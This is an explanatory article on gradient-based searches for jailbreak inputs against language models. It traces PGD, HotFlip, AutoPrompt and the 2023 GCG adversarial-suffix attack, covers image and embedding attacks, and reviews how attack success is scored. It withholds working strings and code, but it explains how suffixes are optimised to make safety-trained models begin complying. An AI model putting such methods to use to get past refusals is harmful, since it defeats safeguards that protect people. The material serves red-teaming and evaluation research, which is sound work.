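# Predictive gradient descent and gradient-based search for inputs that defeat a language model's safety training

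## Gradients, inputs and the name of the technique

Gradient-based input search is a family of methods for finding an input that makes a neural network produce a chosen output. Researchers developed it in the early 2010s against malware detectors and image classifiers. They later applied it to language models, where the chosen output is an answer that the model's developer trained it to refuse. An input that obtains such an answer is called a jailbreak. People also write jailbreaks by hand, but in a gradient search a program calculates from the model's weights which changes to the input should make the chosen output more likely, makes a change, and repeats. One standard form of the search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The similar-sounding term "predictive gradient descent" appears to have no established use as a name for it.

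The account below covers the principle, the mathematics on invented examples and the published results. It omits working strings, target phrases, attack settings and code, because they would help someone run an attack but do little to explain how the attack works.

### What safety training changes

Software splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with its embedding, a list of numbers that the language model keeps for that token. The lists then pass through many layers of arithmetic, which use numbers called weights that are set during training. The result is a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The program picks the next token according to those probabilities, adds it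 to the text and starts again.

Safety training adjusts a model's weights so that it becomes likely to refuse requests its developer has restricted and unlikely to answer them. Suppose that only two tokens could follow a restricted request, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer, and that their scores before safety training are 1 and 3. Softmax gives the answer token a probability of e³/(e¹ + e³), or about 88%. If safety training changes the scores to 5 and 1, that probability falls to about 1.8%. The probability cannot reach zero while the scores are finite, and the weights may still contain whatever the model would need to continue the answer.

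There is indirect evidence that a model's underlying knowledge usually survives safety training. The Centre for Future Generations, in *Can open weight models ever be safe*, counts thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. These are copies of advanced models whose guardrails have been deliberately removed. If safety training had erased the knowledge, removing the refusals would give users little of value. The number of copies does not measure how much they know, so it is only a reason to expect the knowledge to survive. If it does, a search over inputs could succeed without teaching the model anything, by finding an input that moves probability back towards an answer the model can already give.

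### One loss, two things to change

To search by calculation, a program needs a number, called the loss, that measures how far the model's output is from the wanted output. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability of the wanted output. In the example above, an answer with a probability of 1.8% has a loss of about 4.0. At 50% the loss would be 0.69, and at 88% it would be 0.13.

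The gradient is the direction and rate at which the loss changes when something else changes slightly. In *Landscapes and Gradient Descent*, Dive into Deep Learning reduces all the standard training methods to one operation, evaluating the gradient of the loss and stepping in the opposite direction. The textbook uses these steps to change the network's weights. But the loss also depends on the input, so it has a gradient with respect to the input too.

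A model with a single weight shows the difference. Its output is the weight w times the input x, the target output is 6, and the loss is (wx − 6)². Initially w = 2 and x = 1, so the output is 2 and the loss is 16. The gradient with respect to w is 2(wx − 6)x = −8, and the gradient with respect to x is 2(wx − 6)w = −16. Suppose one step of gradient descent subtracts a tenth of the gradient from whichever variable is being adjusted, w or x.

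| | Start | After one training step | After one input-search step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Input x | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Output wx | 2 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Loss | 16 | 10.24 | 0.64 |

Input search holds the model fixed and changes the example, which is the reverse of training. The search gains more in one step here only because of the numbers chosen. In a real network, backpropagation computes both gradients by working backwards from the loss through the layers, so the tools for training a model can also search its inputs. Training produces a new set of weights, whereas a search produces an input that anyone else can then give to the same model.

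Usually only some inputs are allowed. Suppose x must lie between 0 and 2. The search step above went to 2.6, so the program moves x back to the nearest allowed value, 2. This move is the projection in projected gradient descent. At 2, the output is 4 and the loss is 4. The next step goes to 2.8, and the program again moves x back to 2, which is the best allowed input.

### From malware detectors to language models

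*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) describes how to evade programs that classify files as legitimate or malicious. Such a program computes a score for each file and flags those that score above zero. The attacker looks for the lowest score within a fixed distance of the original file by stepping against the score's gradient, returning to the boundary whenever a step goes too far. In a realistic test, Biggio and colleagues used malware in PDF documents, where an attacker can add content but cannot feasibly remove it, and found the detectors easy to evade.

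Deep networks had the same weakness. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a label they chose. They named the results "adversarial examples" and found them for every network and every picture they tried. In one set of photographs, the network labelled every picture an ostrich after changes too slight to notice. Random changes were much less effective. On handwritten digits, noise that made the images hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while optimised changes about sixteen times smaller left none.

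The same paper reported that the altered images often fooled networks other than the one used to make them, an effect now known as transfer. The researchers tested networks on digits altered to fool a different network, and error rates ranged from 2% to 87%. The highest rate was for a pair of simple linear classifiers, while two networks with hidden layers had error rates of 6.6% and 20.3% on digits altered to fool each other.

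Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such small changes matter because the networks are too nearly linear. A linear model multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have an average size of m and an attacker shifts every input by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by εmn. The rise therefore grows with the number of inputs, and a picture has a great many. With a shift of 0.01 and an average weight size of 0.1, the total rises by 0.1 for 100 inputs and by 100 for 100,000 inputs.

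From this they derived the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient with respect to the input once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and changes each pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raises the classifier's error. A simple classifier that distinguished threes from sevens with an error of 1.6% got 99% of the altered digits wrong. Training a larger network on altered digits reduced its error on such inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%, but it was still highly confident when it was wrong.

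Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the single step with many, each followed by a projection, and made PGD the standard test. They also wrote training and input search into one expression:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ is the classifier's weights, x is a picture, y is its correct label and δ is an allowed change to the picture. L measures the classifier's error, so the attacker tries to raise it. An attacker who works by minimising a loss would minimise −L. The inner problem is the attack, which changes the input while θ stays fixed. The outer problem is the defence, which changes θ to keep L low even on the worst input the attack can find.

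A defence that trains a model against an attack is only as good as that attack, so "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" examines how reliable PGD is. Starting the search from 100,000 random points around the same picture produced many different solutions with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. The paper conjectures that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledges that its experiments could not exclude a rare input with a much higher loss that gradients do not lead to. Some harmful changes also pointed partly against the gradient at the original picture, which a purely linear account would not predict.

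An altered picture has to stay close to the original for the model's failure to be meaningful, but a jailbreak can contain obvious gibberish as long as the model complies, which makes the attacker's task easier. The search is harder, however, because tokens are discrete. Pixel values vary almost smoothly, but there is no token halfway between two others, so a step against the gradient can lead to a list of numbers that is not the embedding of any token in the vocabulary. Biggio and colleagues had already noted that a gradient search in a discrete space passes through infeasible points and must look for a feasible neighbour. Some methods for language models search over embeddings directly, even though the result may not correspond to actual tokens. Others, including the 2023 greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) attack, use the gradient only as a guide to which tokens to swap.

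### Who can compute the gradient

Computing gradients by backpropagation requires the model's weights. An attacker who has the weights has white-box access, while one who can only send inputs and see answers has black-box access. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the same terms in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. According to CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits*, white-box attackers in this taxonomy have full knowledge of a system and black-box attackers have only limited access.

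The distinction is older than language models. Biggio and colleagues separated "perfect knowledge" of a detector from "limited knowledge", in which the attacker knows the type of classifier but has neither the trained model nor its training data. Their limited attacker collects similar data, trains a substitute, and runs the gradient search on the substitute, so the attack depends on transfer to the real detector. It helps if the attacker can get the real detector's labels for the collected samples, because the substitute can learn from them.

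Relying on transfer makes an attack weaker. Mądry and colleagues tested their hardened networks against attackers with and without access to the weights. On handwritten digits, the network's accuracy stayed above 89% against the strongest white-box attacks and above 95% against black-box and transfer attacks. On small colour photographs, the figures were 46% and more than 64%. Hiding the weights therefore helped the defender in these tests, though the network still misclassified roughly a third of the photographs under the weaker attacks.

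Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which gives them white-box access. With suitable hardware, they can run the model privately and compute as many gradients as they like, and the developer has no account to suspend or query log to inspect. The developer also cannot easily withdraw the model, since copies spread quickly after a release, as the Centre for Future Generations points out. The *International AI Safety Report*, in its second key update in November 2025, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed models. An attacker whose real target is a closed model can also use an open-weight model as a substitute instead of training one.

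### Projected, predicted and predictive

In papers on adversarial inputs, the P in PGD stands for "projected". Mądry and colleagues use it this way, and recent work on language models follows them.

The nearest literal match to "predictive gradient descent" is gradient prediction, a method from Spotify. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) skip backpropagation during the attack and estimate the input gradient from values the model has already computed in its forward pass. They also combine this with projected gradient descent, which keeps the input within bounds after each gradient step, so a single row of their results can involve both a predicted gradient and a projected step.

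Predicted gradients have a separate and older history in online optimisation, the study of decisions made in successive rounds, each before its loss is known. Lesage-Landry, Shames and Taylor (2019), in *Predictive Online Convex Optimization*, had electricity grids in mind, where an operator adjusts demand using weather forecasts and past consumption. Their method first takes an ordinary gradient step based on the latest round. It then estimates the gradient of the next round's loss and, if the estimate passes a test of accuracy, takes a second, "predictive" step. Another paper from that year, *Prediction in Online Convex Optimization for Parametrizable Objective Functions* (2019), uses a phrase close to "predictive gradient descent" when it refers to "predicted gradient descent steps".

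The grid operator's method resembles the Spotify method mostly in name. The grid operator has to predict because the next loss does not exist yet, so nobody can compute its gradient. Ciosek and colleagues have the model and the loss, so they could compute the exact gradient, but they predict it to save time. *Linear Gradient Prediction with Control Variates* (2025) also aims to save time, but it uses approximate gradients to reduce the computation needed to update a network's weights during training and does not search over inputs.

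## The greedy coordinate gradient attack of 2023

In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety and other institutions described a gradient search that got chat models to answer requests they would normally refuse. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, they called the method greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. It leaves the user's request unchanged and adds a string of tokens after it, known as an adversarial suffix. A program then replaces tokens in the suffix one at a time to make the model more likely to start complying.

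The search requires white-box access to a model, but some of the suffixes also worked on commercial models whose weights the researchers did not have. The researchers told those companies before publishing. Their main results come from two small open-weight models from 2023, and the success rates below are for those models, not current ones.

### Why earlier searches mostly failed

Tokens are discrete, so a search over text has to choose among whole replacements. With a hypothetical vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and a suffix of ten tokens, there are 300,000 ways to replace one token and about 6 × 10⁴⁴ ways to fill the whole suffix, which is far too many to try. The gradient is an unreliable guide to these replacements because it describes only what happens very close to the current input, and replacing a token is a larger jump.

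In June 2023, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues reported in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that two existing search methods, ARCA and GBDA, performed poorly against a chat model with safety training. ARCA replaces one token at a time, guided by gradients computed at several possible replacements. GBDA gives every position a probability for each token in the vocabulary, adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent and then draws tokens from them. The task was to make the model produce a short toxic phrase in the middle of a harmless conversation. Against GPT-2, an older model without safety training, ARCA succeeded in up to 84% of cases. Against Vicuna, a chat model that its developers had fine-tuned to avoid such output, ARCA succeeded in at most 8% of cases and GBDA in at most 1%.

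Either Vicuna was robust or the searches were weak. To test the searches, Carlini and colleagues built cases known to have a solution. They tried huge numbers of inputs on GPT-2 until they found some that made it produce a very unlikely token, and then used ARCA and GBDA to search for any input with the same effect. ARCA solved 11% of these cases and GBDA 3%. When the searches could change ten times as many tokens, ARCA solved only 31% and GBDA 10%.

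A failed search was therefore poor evidence that a model was safe. The test removed the main reason for thinking that Vicuna was robust, but it could not show that Vicuna was vulnerable, because brute force took too much computation to run on any model but GPT-2. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search over text might succeed where the earlier ones had failed. GCG confirmed this about a month later, and two of its authors, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, had also made the conjecture.

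### HotFlip and AutoPrompt

Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the parts of their method already existed in very similar forms. Using gradients to choose replacements goes back to *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which changed characters in news articles to make a classifier assign them the wrong topic.

A one-hot vector represents a character as a list of 0s with a single 1, whose position shows which character it is. HotFlip treats these numbers as if they could vary smoothly, although only complete swaps are allowed. The gradient then has an entry for every possible character at every position in the text. To estimate the effect of a swap, the program subtracts the old character's entry from the new character's entry. It can rank every possible swap after running the classifier forwards once and backwards once, whereas a direct search would have to run the classifier once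 for each swap.

HotFlip made the classifier mislabel more than 90% of the articles with at least 90% confidence. Fooling a classifier by replacing whole words was harder. To preserve each film review's meaning, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only replacements that were close to the original word and the same part of speech. Under these rules, one or two changes fooled a classifier on just 2% of the reviews it had labelled correctly.

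This concern for meaning may be one reason nobody had built something like GCG sooner. Zou and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers had mostly attacked text classifiers, where fooling the model with gibberish proves little because changing the text may also change the correct label. A jailbreak has no correct label to preserve, so it can use gibberish.

Two years after HotFlip, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for a single sequence of tokens that would mislead a model when added to any input, in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. One such trigger cut a model's accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% at recognising that one sentence follows from another.

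Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, then used the same kind of search to find out what language models know. They turned questions into sentences with a blank and searched for extra tokens that would make a model fill the blank correctly. Their program uses the gradient to shortlist replacements, runs the model on each candidate and keeps the one that works best. On a standard set of film reviews, the language model RoBERTa judged 85.2% correctly with a prompt the researchers had written and 91.4% with one AutoPrompt had found, although the added words made no sense to a reader. The search had brought out more of the model's ability than the hand-written prompt did, much as GCG does with a model that has learned to refuse.

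### Aiming for an agreeing opening

Zou and colleagues saw two problems with the obvious loss for the search, which measures how close the model is to producing a complete forbidden answer. A request usually has many possible answers, and the one the attacker picks may be less likely than others that would serve just as well. A suffix optimised for one answer is also unlikely to help with a different request.

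They aimed instead for the first few words of a reply that agrees to the request. A model that begins this way often carries on and answers, for reasons that belong with the studies of what happens inside the model. The loss is again a negative logarithm:

L(x) = −log p(y|x)

where x is everything the model reads, including the request and the suffix, and y is the agreeing opening. The expression p(y|x) is the probability that the model writes y after reading x. The program may change only the part of x that forms the suffix.

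An opening usually has several tokens, so the program multiplies their probabilities, each calculated as if the model had already written the tokens before it. If an opening has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole opening has a probability of 0.36 and the loss is about 1.02. If a new suffix raises the first probability to 0.9 and leaves the others unchanged, the probability of the opening rises to about 0.65 and the loss falls to about 0.43.

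A low loss means only that the model is likely to begin its answer as the attacker intends. The model could then refuse, change the subject or write nonsense. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, Vicuna produced the target insult and then wrote that it was only joking. The loss can guide the search, but researchers have to read or score the full answers to know whether an attack has worked.

### A shortlist from the gradient, then a test

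GCG has to select which token to replace and what to replace it with. A small example without a language model shows why the gradient alone is not enough for this.

Suppose one free slot can hold the word A, B, C or D. The words have the values 0, 1, 2 and −1 respectively, and the loss for a word with value z is (z − 1)². The slot starts with A, so the loss is 1. The gradient at A is 2(0 − 1) = −2, so the loss initially falls at a rate of 2 per unit increase in z. The program estimates how a replacement would change the loss by multiplying −2 by the change in z.

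| Replacement for A | Value z | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| C | 2 | −4 | 0 | 1 |
| D | −1 | +2 | +3 | 4 |

C has the best estimate, but replacing A with C leaves the loss unchanged. The best word is B, which reduces the loss to zero. The estimates are wrong because the loss is curved. When z rises by d from A, the loss changes by d² − 2d, but the gradient gives only the −2d term. The missing d² hardly matters if d is 0.01, but for the change from A to C it is 4, which cancels the estimated decrease.

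A program that relied only on the estimates would never find B. After moving to C, it would compute a gradient of +2, and the new estimates would favour D, even though D has a loss of 4. At D, the gradient is −4 and the estimates favour C again, so the program would alternate between C and D forever.

GCG avoids this by using the gradient only to make a shortlist. A two-word shortlist at A would contain C and B. The program would then compute the true loss for each and choose B. In this example, the shortlist saves only one test, because it rules out only D. In a language model, the gradient covers every token in the vocabulary at every position in the suffix, so the program can test a small fraction of the possible replacements instead of hundreds of thousands.

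In the attack's name, a "coordinate" is one position in the suffix, and "greedy" means that the program makes the best replacement it has tested at each step, without accounting for later steps. The search can miss the best suffix because a good replacement may not be on the shortlist, or because two replacements may help only if the program makes both together.

AutoPrompt has the same two stages, but it picks one position beforehand and tests replacements only there, while GCG draws its candidates from all the positions in the suffix. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of tests per step and found that this difference had a surprisingly large effect, probably because AutoPrompt wastes a step whenever the position it has picked already holds the best available token.

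### One suffix for many requests

A program can run this search separately for every request, but Zou and colleagues also wanted a suffix that would work on requests it had not been optimised for. They appended the same suffix to several requests, computed a loss for each and minimised the total. They called the result a universal attack, and Wallace and colleagues had also called their triggers universal.

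Suppose the word chosen in the four-word example must also work for a second request, whose loss is (z − 3)². B has a loss of 0 on the first request and 4 on the second, for a total of 4. C has a loss of 1 on each, for a total of 2. The program would now choose C, although B is better for the first request alone.

Adding up the losses across requests favours tokens that help with many requests over tokens that depend on the wording of one. This doesn't guarantee that the suffix will work on other requests, so the researchers tested it on new ones. They also added up losses from more than one model to make the suffixes that they tried on commercial systems.

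### Results on Vicuna and Llama 2

Zou and colleagues ran white-box tests on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chat model from Meta. To test these models, they compiled AdvBench, which contains about 500 harmful strings and about 500 requests for harmful behaviour, and used it in three kinds of test.

For each of the first 100 strings, the program searched for an input that would make the model write that string exactly. The optimised tokens made up the user's entire message. For each of the first 100 behaviours, it searched for a separate suffix to add to the request. Finally, it optimised one suffix on 25 requests, and the researchers tried that suffix on 100 new ones.

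The 2023 paper compared GCG with AutoPrompt, GBDA and PEZ. PEZ adjusts embeddings by gradient descent and repeatedly moves them to the nearest real tokens. *HarmBench* (2024), a later framework for testing attacks and refusals, calls this step "nearest-neighbor projection". It resembles the projection in projected gradient descent, except that the allowed inputs are isolated points.

| Search | Exact strings: Vicuna | Exact strings: Llama 2 | Separate suffixes: Vicuna | Separate suffixes: Llama 2 | One suffix, new requests: Vicuna | One suffix, new requests: Llama 2 |
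|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 3% | 1% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 95% | 45% | 98% | 35% |
| GCG | 88% | 57% | 99% | 56% | 98% | 84% |

GCG's best-known results are that it elicited 99 of 100 behaviours from Vicuna and matched 88% of target strings exactly, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt and none for PEZ or GBDA. But AutoPrompt did almost as well on Vicuna's behaviours, eliciting 95 of 100 with a separate suffix for each, a gap small enough to be chance. The two methods tied at 98% on new requests. Most of the success in breaking Vicuna's refusals should therefore be credited to what the methods shared, which was aiming for a reply that opens by agreeing and testing a shortlist of candidates. AutoPrompt had existed since 2020, but its creators had not used it for this purpose.

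GCG's improvement over AutoPrompt is clearer on the exact strings and on Llama 2. With one suffix for many requests, GCG succeeded on 84% of new requests to Llama 2, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt. PEZ and GBDA, which make gradual changes and then have to convert the result back to real tokens, did badly on every test. This is consistent with what Carlini and colleagues had found with GBDA a month earlier.

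When GCG optimised a separate suffix for each request on Llama 2, the suffixes succeeded 56% of the time. A single suffix succeeded more often on requests that were not used to find it. The two tests used different samples of requests, but the difference is large, and it suggests that a working suffix existed for many of the 44 failures and the search did not find it. So even with GCG, a failed search did not show that a model would resist every suffix.

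### What an exact match and an elicited behaviour leave out

AutoPrompt got Vicuna to write an exact target string in 25% of cases and to make a reasonable attempt at what a request asked for in 95%. The first measure was much stricter, because the strings averaged 16 tokens and a single wrong token counted as failure. A model that got each of 16 tokens right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would write the whole string correctly only 44% of the time. The second measure accepted any reasonable attempt, so thousands of different answers could qualify.

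A program can check for an exact match by comparing two strings, so no judge is needed. A match is good evidence of close control over the model. But the attacker must already have the text, so the output gives them no new information, and a high match rate does not show that the model would help anyone with a task.

The behaviour test measures something closer to what developers want safety training to prevent. Its weakness is that someone has to decide what counts as a reasonable attempt. Zou and colleagues point out that models differ in their ability to give correct instructions, and that a person may need to judge whether a response amounts to a refusal. They therefore count attempts, so an answer can be scored as a success even if it is wrong, incomplete or too vague to use.

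Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, argued that this kind of generosity was common in research on jailbreaks. Their scoring system gives zero to a refusal. Any other answer gets the average of two ratings from 0 to 1, one for how specific it is and one for how convincing. An evasive or meaningless answer also scores zero.

To check the system, they paid five people to rate 1,361 responses to jailbreaks and compared the ratings with those of several automatic judges. A program that only looked for refusal phrases overrated the jailbreaks by an average of 0.48 on the same scale. A language model applying StrongREJECT's written scoring rules overrated them by 0.01. The 17 jailbreaks in this comparison included many from social media and earlier papers, so the size of the error may differ for GCG.

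Souly and colleagues also found faults in AdvBench. A language model wrote its requests, and 24 of the 520 in the version they examined were for bomb-making instructions. A suffix that works on one of these will probably work on the others, so 100 requests from the set carry less information than 100 unrelated ones.

### GCG under other judges

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) reran GCG on 50 AdvBench requests, chosen to avoid near-duplicates, and scored the answers in three ways. On Vicuna, GCG succeeded on 90% of the requests according to a check for refusal phrases, 36% according to a trained classifier and 34% according to a language model using the StrongREJECT criteria. On Llama 2, the rates were 34%, 4% and 18%, respectively. The researchers used their own settings and did not try to reproduce the 2023 scores.

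They also sent the requests without any suffix. Under the StrongREJECT criteria, Vicuna gave a harmful answer to 24% of these plain requests, so the suffix added only ten percentage points. Llama 2 answered none of them when asked once, so all of its 18% came from the attack. By this measure Vicuna was already an easy target, and a success rate of 99% on it is weaker evidence of GCG's strength than a lower rate on Llama 2.

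In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent each plain request to Llama 2 a hundred times, using ordinary random sampling. For half of the requests, an automatic judge applying the StrongREJECT criteria rated at least one answer harmful. An informal check by hand found a share of about 42%. These results are consistent with safety training making harmful answers unlikely but not impossible, although nobody had independently checked the judge for this use.

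In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran GCG on all 520 AdvBench requests with Llama 2 and Llama 3, then gave all 1,040 answers to each of eight automatic judges. One of the researchers also labelled every answer by hand. The success rates from the automatic judges ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while the human labels gave 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3.

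All eight judges rejected 918 of the answers and accepted ten. They disagreed about the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers the human had labelled as successes. Some disagreements were about definitions, such as whether an absurd fake news story does any harm. Others were mistakes. For example, one judge flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. One judge rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable than Llama 3, and another rated Llama 3 as clearly more vulnerable, although the human labels showed little difference between them.

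These rates for Llama 2 are far below the 56% and 84% that Zou and colleagues reported. The choice of judge cannot explain the gap, since even the highest rate from any of the eight judges was below 8%. Differences in how the researchers ran the search or generated the answers probably account for most of it. Both sets of figures are called success rates and come from the same attack on the same model, with largely the same requests, but they measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the problem is general, and that many claims about which system is safer or which attack is stronger rest on "apples-to-oranges comparisons" of success rates.

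GCG did much worse on a newer model than it had in 2023. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran it on three open-weight models with requests from AdvBench and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. The success rate was 62.6% on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion weights, 39.9% on a Llama model with a billion, and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, which has about 20 billion. Judging by a check for refusal phrases instead gave success rates of 93.3% and 68.7% on the two smaller models. That check didn't work on GPT-OSS-20B, because the model rarely used the expected phrases in the reasoning it wrote out.

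Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to size, arguing that a larger model has a more complicated loss for the program to search. Their experiment cannot separate size from other causes, because the three models come from different developers who trained them differently. They also limited the length of the search to save computation, which may partly explain the 4.0%.

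## Search over images and embeddings

The greedy coordinate gradient attack tests whole token replacements because no token lies halfway between two others. Images are easier to search because a digital photograph usually stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, so a program can treat the values as continuous, follow the gradient, and round to the nearest level at the end. Rounding changes a value by at most half a level, or about 0.2% of the full range, which is usually too little to undo the result of the search. Embeddings are also continuous, but a user cannot enter one as text.

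### The projected gradient descent update

With a continuous input, each step of projected gradient descent follows one formula:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α∇L(xₜ) )

Here xₜ is the input after t steps, ∇L(xₜ) is the gradient of the loss at that input, and α is the step size. Π projects the result onto the nearest allowed input.

Mądry and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by at most a fixed amount and used only the sign of each gradient entry. Suppose two pixels have values of 0.50 and 0.20, neither may move by more than 0.05, and each step is 0.03. If the loss falls when the first pixel gets brighter and the second gets darker, one step takes them to 0.53 and 0.17. A second step would take them to 0.56 and 0.14, past the limit, so the projection returns them to 0.55 and 0.15. Using the sign suits a per-pixel limit because one pixel's unused allowance cannot go to another.

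Mądry and colleagues found many solutions around a single picture, and these lay about as far apart as random points in the allowed region. Because the solutions are so spread out, a search program doesn't need much luck to reach one.

### Attacking chat models through a picture

In the June 2023 paper that found text searches ineffective, Carlini and colleagues also attacked chat models that accept pictures. An image network processes the picture, and another component converts the result into lists of numbers like those that represent tokens. The language model takes these lists as input along with the text. Backpropagation can run through the whole system, from the model's answer back to the pixels.

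The researchers started with an image of random noise and used PGD to change it so that the model would be likely to begin its answer with a chosen toxic phrase. They set no effective limit on how far the image could change, since a jailbreak image does not have to resemble anything. GPT-4's image features and Google's Gemini were not yet publicly available, so the researchers tested three small open systems, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter. The attack succeeded every time on all three.

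Mini GPT-4 feeds its pictures to Vicuna without changing Vicuna's weights. The best text search had succeeded against Vicuna in at most 8% of cases, but the search over pixels always succeeded against much the same language model. This is strong evidence that the text attacks had mostly failed because searching over text is difficult.

The pictures needed only small changes from the initial noise. The average change was smallest for LLaVA, at 0.86 on the paper's distance measure, compared with 2.5 to 3.9 for the other systems. Those averages are about 3 to 4.5 times LLaVA's, although Carlini and colleagues call LLaVA ten times more vulnerable.

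An answer counted as a success if it contained the toxic phrase, so the 100% rate is weak evidence of how much harm the answers could do. In one example, a model that had refused to explain how to get away with murder complied when the request came with an optimised image. Its advice was poor, which the researchers attributed to the model's limited ability.

### How much a failed search is worth

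Carlini and colleagues tested the text searches on problems with known solutions. The problems came from passages after which GPT-2 almost always writes the same token. After "Barack", for instance, it nearly always writes "Obama", but it may write a closing bracket if the preceding text makes the name appear to be inside brackets. The searches had to find text that made GPT-2 write the rarer token.

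The better search, ARCA, solved only 11% of these problems, so its failure to find a jailbreak would be weak evidence that none exists. Suppose the initial probability that a model has no working jailbreak is 50%. A failed search would raise that probability to about 53% if the search finds existing jailbreaks 11% of the time, compared with about 99% if it finds them 99% of the time. The 11% comes from GPT-2, and the researchers expected models with safety training to be harder to attack, so ARCA's success rate on those models may be lower and its failures even weaker evidence.

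Carlini and colleagues concluded that an attack should at least pass tests like these before anyone relies on it to judge a defence. The image attacks were also part of why they expected a better text search to succeed. The language model receives an image as embeddings, so these attacks had proved that some embeddings lead to harmful answers. This does not guarantee that some text does too, because most embeddings do not correspond to any token.

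### Searching over embeddings directly

Someone with a model's weights can skip the image and feed optimised embeddings directly into the language model. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) did this with open-weight models in *Soft Prompt Threats*, adding a few adjustable embeddings after each request without limiting their values. For nearly every request, at least one answer produced during the search counted as a success. In one comparison, counting only one answer per request lowered the success rate from 100% to 68.5%.

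Schwinn and colleagues also attacked a version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The search's target was an opening that agreed to answer a question but did not contain the answer, so the attack could not copy the answer from it. The attack still recovered more of the supposedly forgotten facts than direct questions did. This is better evidence that knowledge can survive such training than the popularity of uncensored models is. However, they found that asking the same question many times with suitable random sampling could also be a strong attack.

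These attacks are a realistic danger for open-weight models, because an attacker who runs the model can supply any numbers as input. They can't be used directly against a chat service that accepts only text, because a program would first have to turn its result into tokens.

### Mixtures of tokens and the rounding gap

Relaxation applies gradient descent to mixtures of real tokens. Each slot in the text holds a mixture, such as 60% of one token and 40% of another, and the model receives the weighted average of their embeddings. Gradient descent can adjust these percentages because they vary smoothly. At the end of the search, the program has to choose one token for each slot, usually the one with the largest percentage.

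Success on embeddings does not show that a typed prompt would also work, because the search can find a mixture of words that no single word matches. Suppose a slot can hold word A, with value 0, or word B, with value 1. A mixture with a share z of B has the value z, and the loss is (z − 0.4)². The search starts at A, where the loss is 0.16 and the gradient is −0.8. Subtracting half the gradient moves z to 0.4, a mixture of 60% A and 40% B with zero loss. Rounding to the nearest word gives A again, with a loss of 0.16, and B would have a loss of 0.36.

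Rounding can also miss a typed prompt that works. If the loss is (z − 0.4)²(1.1 − z) instead, the search still moves toward z = 0.4 and rounding still gives A, although B now has a much lower loss.

| Input | Value z | First loss | Second loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word A | 0 | 0.16 | 0.176 |
| Mixture | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Word B | 1 | 0.36 | 0.036 |

Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, and an optimised embedding can be far from that of any token. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes an attack that optimises a single embedding. The nearest available tokens were often farther from that embedding than it could be moved without the attack failing.

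In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) optimised embeddings to make GPT-2 perform ordinary tasks, such as judging whether film reviews were favourable, while keeping the embeddings close to an unrelated text chosen beforehand. This constraint lowered average accuracy on the film reviews only from 92.4% to 91.9%, even though rounding the embeddings gave almost exactly the unrelated text. These cases may not be typical, because the researchers deliberately looked for them, but they show that the nearest text can be a very poor description of what an embedding does.

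The conversion to tokens is still a weakness of gradient search. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) calls gradient attacks on text "brittle" because of it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that automated searches consistently found worse failures in image classifiers than people could, but that people writing jailbreaks by hand still do better than automated searches against language models.

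Attacks on embeddings may still help predict which models are vulnerable to text attacks. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) compared quick tests, including attacks on embeddings and plain requests, with the success of a whole collection of attacks that require far more computation. The rank correlation reached 0.94, with the quick tests using about a thousandth of the computation. A developer could use such a test to decide which models to examine first, even though it would not produce a prompt that anyone could type.

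### Projected gradient descent on text

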